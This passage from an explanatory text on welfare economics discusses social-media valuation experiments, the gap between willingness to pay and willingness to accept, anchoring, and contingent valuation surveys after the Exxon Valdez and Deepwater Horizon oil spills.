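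A student might also pay for everyone to leave TikTok because she thinks it is bad for other people, which would make her payment a case of Sen's commitment and not a measure of harm to her. This motive is especially plausible for non-users, 83% of whom would pay something to remove TikTok. To check whether students disliked digital products in general, the researchers asked about map apps, whose existence students valued highly. But students could still have disapproved of social media in particular on moral grounds. The answers also depended on the question. Only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world without it, while the payments of 60% implied that they would be better off if everyone left for four weeks. Some of that 60% may have wanted only a month's break.

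Students at American colleges are not typical of all users, and the averages would probably be different for older people. But Bursztyn and colleagues discovered the trap by asking people what they would pay, so the experiment is not an argument against willingness to pay in general. The figure for quitting alone is useful to a student deciding whether to quit, and the figure for everyone quitting together is more useful to a government deciding whether to restrict the app.

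### Correcting people's preferences

If people's choices are sometimes mistaken, an economist could try to count only the choices that are not. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed respecting people's choices except in "suspect" situations, where there is evidence that their reasoning is impaired. One of their examples is an American visitor to London who looks left, steps into the road and is hit by a car coming from the right. Nobody would infer that he wanted to be hit, and an economist who ignores that choice and assumes he wanted to cross safely is surely doing what he would want.

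Deciding which choices to ignore is harder when people's own choices conflict. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes an experiment with about 2,000 American adults, some of whom received an app that let them set daily limits on their phone use, starting the next day. Although the feature was optional, 89% of them used it, and their social media use fell by 22 minutes a day. They would pay an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks, so the same people who chose to use social media were also willing to pay for help using it less.

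Allcott and colleagues treat the plan made in advance as the better guide to what people want. Using a model based on the experiment, they estimate that people would use social media 31% less without self-control problems. The overuse costs each person about $4.62 over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for all American users. They point out that this doesn't make social media harmful overall. Someone who spends two hours a day on it but would prefer ninety minutes may still value those ninety minutes highly, and the loss from overuse is small compared with most estimates of the total surplus.

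In making this kind of correction, the economist tries to reconstruct what a person would have chosen without mistakes, which assumes that the mistakes hide a consistent set of preferences. Sugden doubts that assumption. In a critique written with Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux, he considers a man who chooses cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of a cafeteria display. The display need not have misled him, since even if he knew everything about both foods and had perfect memory and willpower, he might still feel like eating whichever was at the front. If so, there is no fact about which he really prefers, and an economist who chooses the fruit for him is relying on her own opinion about what he should eat.

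This is a strong objection to correcting choices like the one between cake and fruit, but Sugden can still accept that people make mistakes. The visitor to London would agree that he had made one, and so would the people who returned their winter coats, so an economist can use their own later judgement to correct their choices. The phone users fall somewhere between these cases. Sugden says that economists often side with whichever of a person's "selves" they consider the most rational, whereas he would accept each self's authority over its own decisions. But people would pay $4.20 to have fewer opportunities tomorrow, which is awkward for his opportunity criterion. He could reply that being able to buy such a limit is also an opportunity, but then he has to explain why the self that buys it should be allowed to restrict the self that wants to keep scrolling.

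### The charge of paternalism

Critics often call these corrections paternalistic. Paternalism usually means interfering with a person's choices for her own good, against her judgement. Sunstein admits that officials may struggle to tell when people are making mistakes, and that it is often unclear what the law should do about those mistakes. Even if Wilson's friends are sure she would hate Aspen, it doesn't follow that the government should stop her from buying the house. The government knows much less about her than they do, and the million dollars she would waste is her own.

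But some policies that depart from people's choices are not paternalistic in this sense. Telling Andrews what her insurance would cover, or offering people an app that limits their phone use, leaves the decision to them. A campus ban on TikTok would restrict students, but its supporters could defend it as a way to stop students from harming one another, much like a rule against pollution. Bursztyn and colleagues prefer to target design features that make people afraid of being left out. A ban would be a loss to the roughly 40% of TikTok users who did not place a negative value on its existence, and other students' willingness to pay to be rid of it would not compensate them.

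The charge is also weaker when an official is only estimating the benefits of a public project. If a government pays for clean water in Nussbaum's villages because it expects the women to value the water more once they have it, nobody has to drink it. The government compels only the taxpayers, who would have to pay for any other project too. But officials could use "what people would want if they knew better" to justify whatever they already favour. One safeguard is to correct people's valuations only by what they say or do after trying the thing, as Allcott and colleagues did when they asked users to value Facebook again after a month away. That works well for a phone app or a water supply, but not for a slightly lower risk of dying, because people can't try it out before valuing it.

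## Does each person have one amount they would pay?

Allcott and colleagues asked people to value Facebook again after a month away from it, which makes sense only if each person has some amount that experience could correct. Suppose the woman in the downpour has such an amount, the $12 she would pay for an umbrella. If the shopkeeper had given her the umbrella and another pedestrian offered to buy it, she should sell it for very little more than $12. But in experiments with ordinary goods, owners usually ask for two or three times what other people will pay.

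### Why the two amounts should be close

Standard theory allows only a small difference between willingness to pay (WTP) and willingness to accept (WTA) for something like an umbrella. Suppose the least the woman would take for it is some amount A. If she sells at that price, she has no umbrella and A more dollars, and is exactly as well off as before. So A is also the most she would now pay to get the umbrella back. If WTP(m) is what she would pay when she has m dollars and no umbrella, then:

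WTA = WTP(m + WTA)

The least the woman would accept for the umbrella is therefore the most she would pay for it if she were richer by that same amount. Horowitz and McConnell (2000), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay and the Income Effect*, credit this relationship to Sugden. Another $12 in her purse would hardly change what she would pay for an umbrella, so she should be willing to sell it for a few cents over $12.

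Substitutes also narrow the gap between the most a person would pay for an item and the least she would accept to sell it. If the shop next door sells an identical umbrella for $10, she has no reason to pay more than $10 for this one. If she already owns it, she has no reason to refuse $10.50 for it, because she could buy another and keep 50 cents.

Hanemann (1991), in *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, showed that the gap can be large, without anyone being irrational, when nothing can replace the good. People's wealth limits what they can pay but not what they can demand. Imagine a man with $50,000 and a view of the sea that nothing he could buy would replace. Suppose m dollars give him utility of −1/m, so each extra dollar adds less than the last, and his utility from money stays below zero however much he has. The table shows how much he would accept to lose the view, given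 how much he would pay to keep it.

| Most he would pay for the view | Least he would accept to lose it |
|---|---|
| $500 | $510 |
| $5,000 | $6,250 |
| $20,000 | $100,000 |
| $25,000 or more | No amount is enough |

The gap is huge if the view means a great deal to him and trivial if he would pay only $500 for it. In this example, irreplaceability matters only for things that are also important. It could therefore explain why someone would refuse any sum for their eyesight, but not why they would demand a high price for a mug.

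### The mug experiments

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, gave coffee mugs to half the students in a class of 44 at Cornell. The campus bookstore sold the same mugs for $6. The owners marked the prices at which they would sell, and the other students the prices at which they would buy. Because the mugs went to alternate seats, the two halves of the class should have liked them about equally, and about 11 of the 22 mugs should have changed hands. Over four rounds, the students made 4, 1, 2 and 2 trades. The median owner wanted $5.25, while the median buyer offered $2.75 in the first round and $2.25 in the others.

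The students had understood the rules. They had just traded tokens that the experimenters would redeem for cash, and they made almost exactly the number of trades that theory predicts.

In a later experiment with 77 students, Kahneman and colleagues added a group of "choosers", who had no mug and decided, at each price, whether to take a mug or the money. The median amounts were $7.12 for sellers, $3.12 for choosers and $2.87 for buyers. Sellers and choosers would both go home with either a mug or cash, so a difference in wealth can't explain why sellers wanted more than twice as much as choosers. It can't plausibly explain the gap between sellers and buyers either, because by the formula above, an extra $7.12 of income would have to raise what a student would pay for a mug by $4.25.

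Knetsch had found the same reluctance to trade in an experiment that didn't involve money. He gave mugs to one class and chocolate bars to another, then offered each class a swap. In the class that started with mugs, 89% ended up with one, compared with 10% of the class that started with chocolate. When a third class chose between the two, 56% took the mug.

### How large the gap is

Horowitz and McConnell (1999), in *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies*, collected results from 45 studies of goods that ranged from chocolates to nuclear waste sites. On average, the least people would accept as compensation was 7.17 times the most they would pay. A few extreme results raised that average well above the median of 2.60. The highest ratio included was 113, after they excluded one of 2,858. The average ratio also varied with the type of good.

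| Type of good | Average ratio of WTA to WTP |
|---|---|
| Public or non-market goods | 10.4 |
| Health and safety | 10.1 |
| Ordinary private goods | 2.9 |
| Lotteries | 2.1 |
| Getting something sooner or later | 2.0 |

Tunçel and Hammitt (2014), in *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity*, found an overall ratio of 3.28, with 6.23 for environmental goods and 5.09 for health and safety. They analysed the logarithms of the ratios, which reduces the influence of extreme results and probably explains some of the difference from the earlier average.

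Both reviews find the largest gaps for things like clean air and safety, which are hard to replace, as Hanemann's result would suggest. Adamowicz, Bhardwaj and Macnab tested the idea more directly in *Experiments on the Difference between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (1993). Offering people a substitute for the good narrowed the gap, but a significant difference remained.

Horowitz and McConnell used the formula above to work out how much of the gap standard theory could explain. If someone would accept three times what she would pay for a mug, theory implies that she would spend about 67 cents of each extra dollar of income on mugs. For the average good in their review, the figure is 86 cents. In surveys that compare richer and poorer respondents, a 1% rise in income generally goes with a rise of less than 1% in willingness to pay. The observed gaps would require a rise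 of at least 80%. Hanemann's explanation may well be right for a home or a person's eyesight, but it can't account for most of the gaps researchers have measured.

### Loss aversion and misunderstanding

Kahneman and colleagues explain the gap by loss aversion, a tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. If gaining a mug is worth G to a student, and losses count λ times as much as gains, she will want λG to give it up. If G is the choosers' $3.12 and λG is the sellers' $7.12, then λ is about 2.3. The buyers valued the mug almost as highly as the choosers did, so paying does not seem to have felt like much of a loss to them. Loss aversion can also explain why the tokens traded so freely, since people do not feel a loss when they exchange a $5 bill for $6.

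Another explanation is that participants misunderstand the task. People who are used to haggling may ask for too much and offer too little out of habit, even when honest answers would serve them best. Experimenters can arrange this by drawing the price at random after everyone has named an amount. A seller who would accept $4 but asks for $7 then gains nothing by exaggerating, and misses the sale if the price turns out to be $5.

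In *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap, the "endowment effect," subject misconceptions* (2005), Plott and Zeiler combined the precautions that earlier experimenters had used separately, including anonymity, practice and extensive training in how the price would be set. They found no gap, but this result seems to depend on the good. Isoni, Loomes and Sugden reassessed the article and confirmed that the gap for mugs disappeared under these procedures, but they found a persistent gap for lotteries. That gap was also present in data that Plott and Zeiler had collected but not published in the article. Plott and Zeiler (2011) replied that they had aimed to test claims about goods such as mugs and candy bars, for which the right procedures can make the gap appear or disappear.

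Even for mugs, the result has not always replicated. Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, trained their participants in the same way and still found a gap, even among people who had made no obvious mistakes in the practice rounds. This is hard to explain if confusion is the main cause.

### Two amounts that hardly go together

Most of these experiments compared one group's selling prices with another group's buying prices, so they could not show how one person's two amounts are related. Chapman, Dean and colleagues asked the same people for both amounts in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion* (2023). Their 4,000 participants, who were representative of American adults, priced lottery tickets, such as one with a 50% chance of winning about $10. Participants would accept 90% of a ticket's average payoff but would pay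 only 68% of it, or $4.50 and $3.40 for a ticket that pays $5 on average. About 58% of participants wanted more to sell than they would pay, 12% gave equal amounts, and 30% would pay more than they would accept.

More surprisingly, the two amounts were almost unrelated. The correlation was about −0.1, although someone who would pay a lot for a ticket should also want a lot to part with it. People who gave a high selling price for one ticket usually gave a high selling price for another, and their buying prices were similarly consistent, so careless answers are not a good explanation. Selling prices also correlated with the sums people said, in other questions, they would take in place of a gamble, and buying prices correlated with how good they said a gamble would have to be before they gave up a certain sum. People seem to have one fairly stable attitude to risk when they are holding a gamble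 and a different one when they are holding cash.

If the usual version of loss aversion caused the gap between selling and buying prices, people who are especially averse to losses in gambles should also have the largest gaps. Chapman and colleagues measured loss aversion in three ways and found no sign of this, and on one measure the relationship ran in the opposite direction. Loss aversion could still explain the gap if people dislike losing objects and losing money to different degrees. One German study did find the predicted link for a physical object, but a later survey representative of the German population did not.

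*Who's biased?* (Yechiam, Ashby and Pachur, 2016) gives another reason to doubt that loss aversion makes sellers exaggerate. In 35 articles on lotteries, selling prices were higher than buying prices but closer to the average payoff. If sellers were exaggerating, we would expect their prices to be further from it. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a cautious person can reasonably value a gamble at less than its average payoff, and there may be no "correct" price.

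The low correlation is also hard to explain if the gap comes from misunderstanding. If people habitually asked high and offered low, the two amounts would differ, but people who liked the lottery more than others would still give higher figures for both. Dropping inattentive participants made no difference. The correlation was 0.32 among the 5% who scored highest on a short intelligence test, which gives the theory some support. Perhaps people who understand the questions very well do have something closer to a single value in mind, although 0.32 is still low for two measures of the same thing.

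Chapman and colleagues suggest several theories that would fit better. In one, people are unsure what a thing is worth to them, so they have a range of amounts in mind and act cautiously. A woman who thinks a mug might be worth anything from $2 to $5 to her will not sell it for less than $5, in case she gives up something valuable, and will not pay more than $2, in case she wastes her money. This theory fits the experience of pricing something unfamiliar, but it does not explain the 30% of participants who would pay more than they would accept.

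The amount a person would pay for something and the amount they would demand to give it up may be more closely related for goods other than lottery tickets. A lottery ticket offers everyone the same chance of the same prize, but some people love the sea while others are indifferent to it. Those who love it would probably pay more for a sea view and also demand more to lose it.

### Anchoring

In 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec reported that even irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay. They showed 55 MIT business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars and said whether they would buy each product at that price. The students then stated the most they would pay for each product, knowing that they might really have to buy.

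Students whose last two Social Security digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Psychologists call this anchoring, because people keep their later judgements close to the first number they consider. Yet nearly all the students would pay more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for the better wine than for the worse one. Ariely and his co-authors called this pattern "coherent arbitrariness", meaning that people know which things they value more but base the general level of their offers on whatever number is at hand.

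Later experiments have mostly found weaker effects. When Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the procedure in 2012, they found very weak anchoring for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. In 2020, Konstantinos Ioannidis, Theo Offerman and Randolph Sloof used an obviously random price for a bottle of wine and found no effect in a large sample. Lunzheng Li, Maniadis and Constantine Sedikides estimated a moderate average effect in a 2021 meta-analysis.

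So an arbitrary number can probably shift what people will pay, but it is unlikely to triple the amount. The students' consistent rankings are useful to officials who only want to know whether residents prefer a park or a library. They are less helpful in a cost-benefit analysis, which compares what people would pay with what a project costs. If a keyboard costs $30, the students with high digits would pay enough to cover it and those with low digits would not, even though both groups rank it above the trackball.

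### Whether experience closes the gap

Defenders of willingness to pay can reply that these are beginners' mistakes. People who often trade a good, and who stand to lose real money, should learn to name similar amounts whether buying or selling. Tunçel and Hammitt found that the gap is smaller when people have experience valuing the good, in real markets or repeated trials, and when the procedure gives them a reason to answer honestly. Shogren, Shin and Kliebenstein (1994), in *Resolving Differences in Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, found that the two amounts converged for candy bars and coffee mugs.

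Kahneman and colleagues, however, used real money and saw no convergence over four rounds. In their review, Horowitz and McConnell found no significant difference between real and hypothetical transactions, and described the evidence on practice as mixed. Shogren and colleagues found that the gap for a reduction in health risk persisted even when people took part in the market repeatedly. Horowitz and McConnell also point out that people cannot practise selling things like the air over their town, so practice matters least for the decisions in which the gap is most important.

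For public goods, the best support for the reply comes from *Revisiting the Gap* (Vossler, Bergeron and colleagues, 2020). They surveyed people about protecting wetlands in northern Quebec, asking each person a single yes-or-no question, presented as a vote that would advise the government. They also asked how much respondents thought their answers would influence the decision. Among people who thought they had at least a moderate chance of influencing it, willingness to accept was only 1.0 to 1.2 times willingness to pay. When they left these beliefs out of the analysis, the ratio was implausibly large and very imprecise.

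This suggests some of the enormous ratios in older surveys came from people who did not take the question seriously. But the researchers did not choose who would believe the survey mattered. People who trust the government to listen may differ in other ways from people who don't, so the result does not show that convincing the sceptics would close the gap for them too.

### Who is entitled to the good

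Where a gap remains, an analyst has to decide which amount to use. Suppose a company would gain $400,000 by draining a marsh near a town of 10,000 households. Each household would pay $20 to save the marsh and would want $65 to accept its loss, a ratio close to Tunçel and Hammitt's average. If the company has the right to drain the marsh, the residents would pay at most $200,000 to stop it, so draining passes the cost-benefit test. If the residents have the right to keep the marsh, the company would have to pay them $650,000, so draining fails the test.

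Both figures could be accurate. The analyst has to know whether the residents have a right to keep the marsh or the company has a right to drain it, and better data on what the residents would pay or accept won't settle that. Horowitz and McConnell say that the ratio measures the effect of how a property right is assigned. They suggest, roughly, that the public would preserve seven times as much land if it owned the development rights as it would if it had to buy them. That seems too simple, because a sevenfold difference in the value people state for land need not produce a sevenfold difference in how much is preserved. If draining the marsh were worth $700,000 to the company, for example, the company would drain it whoever had the right.

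Economic models often imply, as with the confectioner and the doctor, that if bargaining is easy, whoever values a right most will end up with it, no matter who has it first. Hoffman and Spitzer, in *Willingness to Pay vs. Willingness to Accept*, explain that these models assume people value a thing equally whether or not they own it. Kahneman and colleagues tested this with 35 pairs of students. The winner of a simple game got a chocolate bar and could sell it to the loser. If the assumption were right, about half of the bars should have changed hands, but only seven did. The students were able to bargain, since 29 of the same pairs had just agreed on a price for a ticket worth $3 to one of them and $5 to the other. First ownership can also decide the result of a compensation test when the thing at stake is a large part of what someone owns, but a chocolate bar is too small a part for that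 to explain why so few were sold.

Researchers mostly ask what people would pay. Vossler and colleagues cite a search of one database of environmental valuations that found fourteen times as many studies of willingness to pay as of willingness to accept. They say that researchers favour willingness to pay even when property rights make willingness to accept the appropriate measure, and that this makes the benefits of public goods look smaller. Whittington, Adamowicz and Lloyd-Smith attribute the reluctance to ask what people would accept to doubts about whether the answers are reliable and confusion about when the question is appropriate. The doubts are understandable, since Horowitz and McConnell had to leave out one safety survey in which 81% of respondents would not accept any amount. But some of those people may have meant what they said, like the man with the view, and asking what they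 would pay instead does not make the risk more acceptable to them.

Sometimes the law has already settled who holds a right. A woman who owns her house has a right to stay in it, so nobody would measure the harm of demolishing it by what she could afford to pay to prevent it. With pollution, it is often harder to say who holds the right. If a factory has dirtied a town's air for thirty years, an official could treat clean air as an improvement and ask what the residents would pay for it. The residents might answer that the factory never had a right to dirty the air, and that the official should ask how much money they would have accepted to put up with the smoke.

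## Can surveys find the value of things that are never sold?

Economists can look for signs of what clean air is worth to the residents of a smoky town, such as lower house prices near the factory. There are no such signs for someone who wants a distant coast kept clean but will never go there. Economists call the value people place on things they will never use non-use value. John Krutilla introduced the idea to economics in a 1967 article, *Conservation Reconsidered*. Resources' *Assessing Damages from the Valdez Oil Spill* traces this value to a wish to preserve nature for future generations, or to a simple sense of stewardship.

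After an oil spill, a court can work out what fishermen lost from the missing catch and the price of fish, and what hotels lost from the drop in bookings. But a woman in Kansas who would give $50 to keep oil off an Alaskan beach buys the same groceries and takes the same holidays whether the beach is clean or covered in oil. Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993), in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, could see "neither obvious nor even subtle behavioral trails" for losses like hers. Her donations to conservation charities would be a poor guide to the size of her loss, since she could give nothing and hope that other people pay.

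Contingent valuation is a survey method that asks what people would pay for something no market sells. It is called contingent because the answers depend on the situation the interviewer describes. The method became important to lawyers in 1989, when a US appeals court ruled in *Ohio v. Department of the Interior* that public authorities could recover non-use losses from polluters if they could measure them reliably. These are losses to people who value a resource without using it. After the ruling, a survey could be worth billions of dollars to one side of a lawsuit.

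### The Exxon Valdez survey

On 24 March 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Alaska and spilled 11 million gallons of oil into Prince William Sound. The State of Alaska was preparing to sue, and paid for the survey that Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (2003) describe in *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*. The researchers spent 18 months developing the questionnaire, with six focus groups and four pilot surveys. Interviewers then visited a random sample of American homes and talked to about 1,000 people for 40 minutes each. About 75% of eligible households took part.

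Interviewers spent almost half the interview explaining what people would be voting on. They used maps and photographs to describe the Sound and the spill. They said that the oil had killed between 75,000 and 150,000 of the area's 1.5 million seabirds and sea ducks, that it threatened no Alaskan bird species with extinction, and that scientists expected the bird populations to recover within three to five years. They showed no pictures of oiled birds, because whenever two designs seemed equally defensible, the researchers chose the one that would lower people's stated willingness to pay.

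The interviewers then described a programme to prevent another spill like it. For ten years, until all tankers had double hulls, two Coast Guard ships would escort each tanker through the Sound and contain the oil if an accident happened. Oil companies would pay a special tax towards the programme, and each household a one-time federal tax. The researchers had considered collecting the money through higher oil prices, but Iraq had just invaded Kuwait and petrol prices were unstable. They chose a single payment because people in the focus groups did not feel committed to payments many years ahead.

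Finally, the interviewer named one of four prices, chosen at random for each household, and asked whether the person would vote for the programme. Just before the vote, the interviewer read out some reasons for voting no, such as having better uses for the money, so that nobody would feel rude about refusing.

A yes-or-no vote on a programme with a stated tax gives people less reason to exaggerate than a question about the most they would pay. Asked for her maximum, someone who wants to make a point about oil companies can say "$5,000" without having to pay it. But if she thinks her vote might affect the decision, and that the government would then make her pay the stated tax, her best choice is to vote yes only if the programme is worth at least that much to her.

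### From votes to a total

| One-time tax | Voted for the programme |
|---|---|
| $10 | 67% |
| $30 | 52% |
| $60 | 51% |
| $120 | 34% |

Nobody in this survey named the most they would pay, but the votes put limits on the average. About 34% would pay at least $120. Support was 51% at $60, so roughly another 16% would pay at least $60 but less than $120. Counting everyone at the lowest amount consistent with the votes gives:

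(0.342 × $120) + (0.164 × $60) + (0.011 × $30) + (0.157 × $10) ≈ $53

This is a conservative estimate because it counts someone who would pay $1,000 as willing to pay only $120, and someone who would pay $9 as willing to pay nothing.

The interviewers also asked each person about a second price, higher if they had voted yes and lower if they had voted no. The answers depended heavily on which price came first. When $60 was the first price, 51% accepted it, but only 26% of the people who first heard $30 went on to accept $60. This looks like anchoring, though Carson and colleagues explain it as suspicion that the government would waste the extra money. Using both answers hardly changes the minimum average, now $53.60, but puts the median at only about $30.

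Using the mean instead of the median adds billions of dollars to the estimate. In their original report, the researchers multiplied the median by the number of English-speaking households and got $2.8 billion. Using a low estimate of the mean gives $4.87 billion, and using the mean from a smooth curve fitted to the answers gives $7.19 billion. The median is roughly the highest tax that would win a majority, so it suits a referendum. A cost-benefit analysis needs total willingness to pay, so it should use the mean, even though a minority with strong feelings can then outweigh everyone else.

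Even the lowest of these totals is far larger than what the spill cost people who use the Sound. Hausman, Leonard and McFadden estimated the loss from cancelled recreation at about $4 million. Exxon settled with the state and federal governments for $1 billion, on top of more than $2 billion it had spent on response and restoration.

Some features of the answers are reassuring. Only three of the 1,043 respondents agreed to pay more than 2% of their income, and a different survey organisation got almost identical results two years later. But people can repeat a mistake, so getting similar answers twice does not show that respondents would really pay.

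### When "no" is a protest

A person may vote no because the programme isn't worth the money to her, or because she doubts it would work, dislikes taxes, or thinks somebody else should pay. About 18% of the Exxon Valdez respondents said that Exxon or the oil companies should bear the whole cost, before the interviewer asked why anyone opposed the programme. They were willing to pay much less than otherwise similar people who did not protest. Carson and colleagues used a statistical model of the answers to estimate that median willingness to pay would have been $37 instead of $30 if nobody had protested in this way.

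Economists call a refusal to pay a protest answer when the person objects to the idea of paying but may still value the thing. For example, a man may refuse to pay to restore Prince William Sound after the Exxon Valdez oil spill because he thinks the public already had a right to a clean coast. He may care about the Sound more than his neighbour who agrees to pay, and he might have given a very large figure if the interviewer had asked what compensation he wanted. Someone else may refuse because they think nature should not have a price at all. It would be a mistake to record either answer as a value of zero.

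Leaving protesters out forces the analyst to assume that they would have paid about as much as everyone else. Exclusions can also be extensive. In one experiment at the Research Triangle Institute, William Desvousges and colleagues dropped 32% of the answers to an open-ended question about oil spills, but only 2% of the answers to a yes-or-no version, where they did not try to identify protests. Arrow and colleagues warned that, after enough exclusions, the remaining sample may consist of interested and specially instructed "quasi-experts". Asking people why they voted no helps, but it can't reveal what a protester would have paid if he had accepted the question.

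### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Nobody can check a non-use value against a market price, so critics have mostly tested whether survey answers are consistent with one another. If people are paying to save birds, they should usually pay more to save more of them.

Desvousges and colleagues surveyed 1,205 people at two shopping malls near Atlanta. Each person read that migrating waterfowl were dying in ponds of waste oil, and that regulations could require covers for the ponds. Depending on the version of the questionnaire, the covers would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year. The average amount people said they would pay ranged only from $78 to $88 across the three versions, and the median was $25 each time.

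The results were no better for oil spills. People would pay no more to reduce the damage from all spills than from small ones alone. However, their answers depended heavily on the form of the question. When asked if they would pay $1,000, 34% of respondents agreed, but when people were asked to name their own maximum, only 3% gave $1,000 or more. The researchers concluded that such estimates were not valid or reliable enough to make a company pay damages.

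Arrow and colleagues considered whether people might reasonably care less about each additional bird, but found it hard to see why someone who would pay a substantial sum for the first 2,000 birds would pay nothing for the next 198,000. Daniel Kahneman had found a similar pattern in Ontario, where people would pay only slightly more to clean up all the province's lakes than those in one region.

In 1992, Kahneman and Jack Knetsch proposed that people answering these questions are buying moral satisfaction, the pleasant feeling of having contributed to a good cause. One contribution feels about as good as another, so the number of birds hardly matters. To test the idea, they asked one group how satisfying it would be to contribute to various causes, and found that the ratings predicted fairly well which causes another group would pay most for. But people probably get more satisfaction from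 helping causes they consider more valuable, so the ratings would predict the payments even if people were paying for the good itself.

Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman went further in 1994, arguing that the surveys do not measure preferences for the good at all. A respondent who has never thought about waterfowl in oil ponds may simply approve of saving them, and express her approval in dollars because the survey requires a dollar amount. Diamond and Hausman thought courts would do better with no number than with one produced this way. Anand (2000), in *Decisions vs. Willingness-to-Pay in Social Choice*, shares Sugden's more general doubt about settled preferences, and thinks people often construct a preference only when they need it.

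If Kahneman and Knetsch are right, the woman in Kansas really would pay $50, but another good cause would have pleased her just as much, so the $50 is weak evidence of how much she values the beach. If Diamond and Hausman are right, she may not have any amount in mind. Even if she does have an amount in mind for this particular beach, it might not measure a benefit to her, because she may never hear whether the beach stayed clean, just as Parfit's traveller never learns that the stranger recovered.

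Defenders of the method reply that the bird survey was a poor test. Respondents read that 2,000 birds were "much less than 1%" of the population and that 200,000 were "about 2%", so they may have thought both losses were trivial. They also filled in the questionnaire at a shopping mall, with no interviewer to explain it. Carson and colleagues cite several surveys in which people were willing to pay more for a larger benefit. In their own survey, people who expected a second spill to do much more damage than the first were willing to pay more than average to prevent it. This result is only suggestive, because people who care most about the environment may also expect the worst.

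Both sides had money at stake. Alaska paid for the Exxon Valdez survey, and Exxon sponsored the conference volume that contains much of the early criticism.

### The NOAA panel

A 1990 oil pollution law required the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), a US government agency, to write rules for assessing damages. NOAA asked six experts whether contingent valuation was good enough to use. Two Nobel prize-winning economists, Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, led the panel, which published its report in January 1993.

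Arrow and colleagues concluded that the surveys contain some useful information, and that a good survey could be "the starting point of a judicial process", with judges and juries deciding how much to rely on it. But they set demanding conditions. Researchers should interview a random sample, preferably in person, and ask people to vote on a specific programme at a specific cost. They should remind people of places the damage had not reached and of other things they could do with the money. They should let people decline to vote, and ask everyone who does vote for their reasons. When in doubt, they should choose the option that produces the lower figure.

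The panel also put the burden of proof on the survey's designers. It would judge a survey unreliable if too few people responded, if respondents did not understand the task, or if their answers showed "inadequate responsiveness" to the amount of damage. The panel included the last condition in direct response to studies like the one about birds, but it did not say how much responsiveness would be adequate.

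One of the panel's concerns applies even to people who answer carefully. A household might be willing to pay $50 to prevent a particular spill if that were the only problem it had to consider, but it might not be able to afford $50 for every threatened river, bay and forest. Carson and colleagues deliberately asked about Prince William Sound by itself. They argued that damages should be measured by the compensation people would demand, which is larger than what they would pay, and that asking about a good on its own comes closest to that amount. This argument is reasonable in a lawsuit over one spill. But a government choosing among fifty environmental programmes would overestimate what its citizens would pay for all of them together if it added up values obtained this way.

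### What people say and what they pay

Another worry is that saying yes to an interviewer costs nothing. Economists use the term hypothetical bias for the difference between what people say they would pay and what they pay when the money is real.

Researchers can measure this bias directly for things that shops sell. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, combined 77 studies and found that hypothetical answers were 21% too high on average. The excess was larger for expensive products and for specialty goods, which people find harder to judge. Asking people directly also worked better than inferring their values from hypothetical choices between products, although many marketing researchers had assumed the opposite. A 2005 meta-analysis by James Murphy and colleagues, which included many public goods, found a median ratio of hypothetical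 to real amounts of 1.35, though some ratios were much larger.

Researchers have no clear benchmark for checking survey answers about non-use values. The panel discussed an experiment in Montana in which researchers asked one group whether they would donate to protect two rivers where rare fish spawned, and gave a similar group the chance to donate immediately. More people said they would give than actually gave, but those who gave donated about as much as the others said they would. However, a resident who valued protecting the fish at $20 might still have kept her money and relied on other donors, which she could not do with a tax. Real donations may therefore understate the value people place on the fish, even though hypothetical donations may overstate it.

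Dividing every survey result by 1.21 or 1.35 probably would not correct it reliably. Arrow and colleagues thought that no mechanical correction of this kind was possible, and the variation between goods suggests they were right. An average for goods such as headphones and chocolate is a poor guide to what people would pay to protect sea turtles.

### Deepwater Horizon

The next very large American spill allowed a better test. In 2010, BP's Deepwater Horizon well released about 134 million gallons of oil into the Gulf of Mexico, and the government commissioned a survey of what Americans would pay to prevent similar damage. Conversable Economist's *Contingent Valuation and the Deepwater Horizon Spill* (2018) introduces the study, by Richard Bishop and 19 co-authors, many of whom had worked on the Exxon Valdez survey or written in defence of the method.

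The researchers spent more than three years on the design. Interviewers then visited 3,656 people at home, and each person voted on a programme that would prevent the damage from another such spill within the next 15 years. The interviewers told a random half of the sample that the programme would prevent damage to marshes, birds and recreation. They told the others that it would also prevent harm to dolphins, deep-water corals, snails, young fish and young sea turtles.

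| One-time tax | Voted yes, shorter list of damage | Voted yes, longer list of damage |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | 52% | 58% |
| $65 | 44% | 49% |
| $135 | 36% | 38% |
| $265 | 28% | 35% |
| $435 | 24% | 28% |

Support fell as the tax rose, and was higher for the longer list at every tax level. The minimum average willingness to pay was $136 for the shorter list and $153 for the longer one. Multiplying $153 by 112.6 million households gives about $17.2 billion.

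Respondents were randomly assigned a list, and those who heard the longer one were willing to pay more, which is strong evidence against the claim that respondents ignore what they are buying. It is less clear that the difference is big enough. Dolphins, corals, sea turtles and the rest added only $17, and the uncertainty in the two averages makes that figure imprecise. Perhaps people who had already agreed to pay for the marshes and birds had little left to give. A stricter test would ask one new group about the additional damage alone, and ask people who had already paid for the shorter list how much more they would pay for the rest. If the first group would pay $100 and the second much less, a critic would again suspect that people were buying moral satisfaction, although a tight budget could explain part of the difference.

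The total also depends heavily on the people who accepted the highest price. The 28% who voted for a $435 tax account for about $122 of the $153 average. If a third of them said yes only because it was free to do so, and would really have paid nothing, the average would fall by about $41. Voters would probably have rejected the programme in a real referendum at $65, since only 49% supported it at that price.

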